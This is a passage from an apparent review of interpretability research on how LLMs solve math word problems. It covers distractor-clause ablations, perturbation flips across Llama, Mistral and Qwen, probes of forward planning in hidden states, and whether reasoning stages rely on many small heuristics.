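Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the errors caused by NoOp clauses as a sign of pattern matching, while Cheng and colleagues found ordered computation. Qu and Gomes think both can be right, because an orderly process can fail at one stage. They had Claude Opus 4.7 propose new NoOp clauses and chose the most plausible ones by hand. These clauses reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B's written solutions from 95% to 78%, while neutral remarks containing the same numbers reduced it to 90%.

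The researchers took problems that the model solved with the neutral remark but failed with the NoOp clause, and copied the model's internal states for the problem text from the neutral version into the NoOp version. Copying fully restored the probability of the right answer up to layer 22, but restored almost none of it by layer 36 (0.10). The clause therefore disrupts the solution in the same layers that form the plan.

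To find the attention heads involved, they looked for the first sentence of each wrong solution that used a number found only in the NoOp clause. They then scored every head h by how much it raised the logit of that sentence's first token through its attention to the clause:

score(h) = Σ a(h, p) × w(h, p)

The sum runs over the clause's tokens p, where a is the head's attention to a token and w is how strongly the information the head copies from that token favours starting the sentence. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads favoured the distracted sentence and 134 opposed it. Qu and Gomes switched these heads off on problems the model normally solves, and doubled their output on NoOp problems it had failed.

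| Heads changed | Accuracy on solved problems after switching them off | Accuracy on failed NoOp problems after doubling them |
|---|---|---|
| The 134 opposing heads | 47% | 51% |
| The 163 favouring heads | 6% | 33% |
| All 297 | 2% | 45% |
| Random heads from other layers | 98% | 19% |

Doubling the opposing heads repaired about half of the failures. Doubling random heads repaired 19%, so almost any disturbance could correct some finely balanced failures. Doubling the favouring heads also helped, which is odd if their role is to spread the distraction. Qu and Gomes explain that the score measures a single direct effect, while doubling changes everything a head does throughout the solution.

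They also read 60 of the wrong solutions the model produced with all 297 heads off. In one problem, a fog bank advances 3 miles every 398 minutes, so it needs 5,572 minutes to cover a city 42 miles across. With random heads off, the model planned correctly but miscalculated and answered 5,570. With the 297 heads off, it worked out the time per mile, never multiplied by 42, and answered 398. Two annotators, who did not know which heads were off, agreed that 91% of the failures with the 297 heads off involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% of the failures with random heads off.

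This is good evidence that layers 23 to 36 matter for choosing operations, and weaker evidence that these particular heads do. The random heads all came from outside those layers, so the comparison doesn't show that the chosen heads matter more than other heads in the same layers. The set also isn't very selective, because more than a quarter of the heads in the planning layers passed the threshold. The repair was less successful in Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, doubling the two groups fixed 31% and 37% of failures, against 22% for random heads. In Qwen, the figures were 26% and 24% against 21%, well within the margin of error.

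Some of the wrong plans may also be reasonable readings of an ambiguous clause, since most of the generated clauses in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* were not truly irrelevant. The role of attention, at least, has some support from another model. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended far more to the distracting text when it got simple arithmetic problems wrong than when it got them right. This is a correlation, and a model may also attend to a distractor to rule it out.

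### Failures that differ from model to model

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) found no single location for failures across models. They made 677 pairs, each a GSM8K problem and an altered version. In 341 pairs they changed the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". A flip is a pair where the model solves the original but fails the altered version.

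For the first 60 flips in each model, they replaced the internal states at the altered tokens with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. They also tried to repair all the flips by retraining a few layers and, separately, by adding the average difference between original and altered states. The last column gives the better of the two results.

| Model | Flips with new names | Flips with new number formats | Flips corrected by patching | Flips corrected by repair |
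|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 44% | 43 of 60 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 63% | 3 of 60 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% | 40% | 0 of 60 | 7% |

Han and colleagues call a model's failures localised if patching corrects more than half of them, as in Llama. If patching corrects under a tenth, they compare the effects of switching off different parts of the network. They call the failures distributed if switching off attention layers corrects more answers, as in Mistral, and entangled if switching off MLPs does, as in Qwen. In all three models, the predictions for the two versions of a problem separated at earlier layers when the answer flipped than when it stayed the same. In Mistral, the difference between versions was 1.7 times as large for flipped answers as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer.

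The flip rates look far worse than the small average effect of new names that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported, partly because a flip counts only changes from right to wrong. A model that newly fails 20% of problems and newly solves another 20% has a high flip rate but unchanged accuracy.

The patching results are also hard to interpret, especially for Qwen, where patching corrected none of the flips. If researchers replace the states of all the altered tokens at the first layer, the model is in effect processing the original problem and should solve it. However, "$5" and "5 dollars" may not divide into the same number of tokens, which would make it difficult to match positions between the versions. Switching off the MLP in a single layer did correct 29 of Qwen's 60 flips. In some of those cases, the model was probably so close to giving the right answer that a disturbance was enough, as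 with the random heads in Llama-3.3-70B.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With a method that works on one layer at a time, almost 300 heads spread over 14 layers could easily look like a distributed failure. The studies also tested different kinds of change, and a new number format doesn't require the model to use a different plan. Both studies had more success repairing a Llama model than a Qwen model, which suggests that results from one model family don't necessarily apply to others.

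### How far ahead the hidden states look

If a model forms a plan before it writes, its internal states might also reveal the rest of the solution. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (first titled *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*), using 12 tasks that ranged from school mathematics to general knowledge. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model they had trained on the tasks. For each layer, they trained a small network to take one internal state from the written reasoning and predict the tokens that follow, the total length of the reasoning, or the final answer.

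One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The smaller model went through the list in writing. The probe predicted the answer with 51% accuracy, no better than chance, after the second-to-last digit, and with 97% accuracy after the last. In general-knowledge questions, the probe could partly predict the answer much earlier. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked to respond immediately, so the early signal looks more like an initial guess than a finished solution.

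The other predictions also reached only a short way ahead. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. Early states predicted the length of the reasoning poorly in most tasks. They predicted it well in the digit-counting task, but there the length of the solution follows from the length of the list, which is in the model's input.

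Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly prepare the next step and have no precise global plan. Their results do rule out that these models usually have the answer before writing out the steps, at least in tasks that require long calculations. But a model could plan the steps without having the answer, just as someone can know that Janet's income is (x − y − z) × u before working out that it is $18. Ye and colleagues probed their small models for information about which quantities a solution needs, and Xu and colleagues did not test for that. Qu and Gomes's probes before the first written word fit both findings, since the model had begun to set aside the story's names but the probes could not yet read the numbers or the answer.

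### Many rules inside each stage

As with plain arithmetic, finding stages in order across the layers doesn't rule out a bag of heuristics. The order becomes evidence for stepwise computation when a later stage uses an earlier stage's output, as when a borrowed addition turned 11 and 7 into 18. Even then, each stage could be its own bag of heuristics, with their combined output passed to the next stage.

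The calculation stage probably relies on neurons that respond to results fitting simple rules, such as falling within a certain range. When Naganna and colleagues compared word problems with symbols and code, the neurons shared by all three formats were in Llama-3-8B's later layers, where Cheng and colleagues place the calculation. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, between 94% and 100% of these neurons matched at least one simple rule in every format, though the threshold for a match was generous. On average, only 31% matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. Based on a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests another explanation. A neuron that responds to results leaving remainder 4 after division by 5 may be tracking the last digit, and one that responds to results from 200 to 290 may be tracking a higher digit. The apparent rules would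 then be parts of circuits that each handle one digit.

Researchers know much less about what happens in the other stages. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, came close to isolating one of them. They asked five models to calculate expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3, to spell them out in words, or to say which part to calculate first, as in 6 + 2 * 5. The models used similar circuits to calculate expressions in digits and in words, but a different circuit to spell out the same expressions. However, the study described these circuits in terms of whole attention heads and MLP layers, which is too coarse to reveal rules in single neurons.

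Written reasoning also shows hints of many contributors. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple word problems with and without written steps, then copied the outputs of attention heads from the run with steps into the run without them. Copying any single head made no meaningful difference, but copying a set of heads together moved the model towards the answer it gave with written steps. Either independent rules or a group of heads that all depend on one another would produce this result.

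Qu and Gomes have studied a stage other than calculation most closely, but they sorted its heads by their effect on one distracted sentence, not by what the heads respond to. To find out whether planning is a bag of heuristics, researchers would have to repeat Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic experiment on planning. They would propose cues, such as "eats" or "gives away" for subtraction and "each" or "per" for multiplication, and find the heads and neurons that respond to them. For each new problem, they would predict which of these heads and neurons should push towards the right operation, switch those off, and compare the damage with the damage from switching off the same number of others in the same layers.

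If the stage is a bag of heuristics, removing the matching parts one by one should gradually weaken the model's support for the right operation. The model should also do worst on problems with conflicting cues, such as one that says a character gives away apples, which suggests subtraction, but asks how many there were at the start, which requires addition. If the model instead works from the relations between the quantities, misleading verbs should matter little, and the same parts should be necessary however the story is worded. Nobody appears to have run this test on any stage except calculation.
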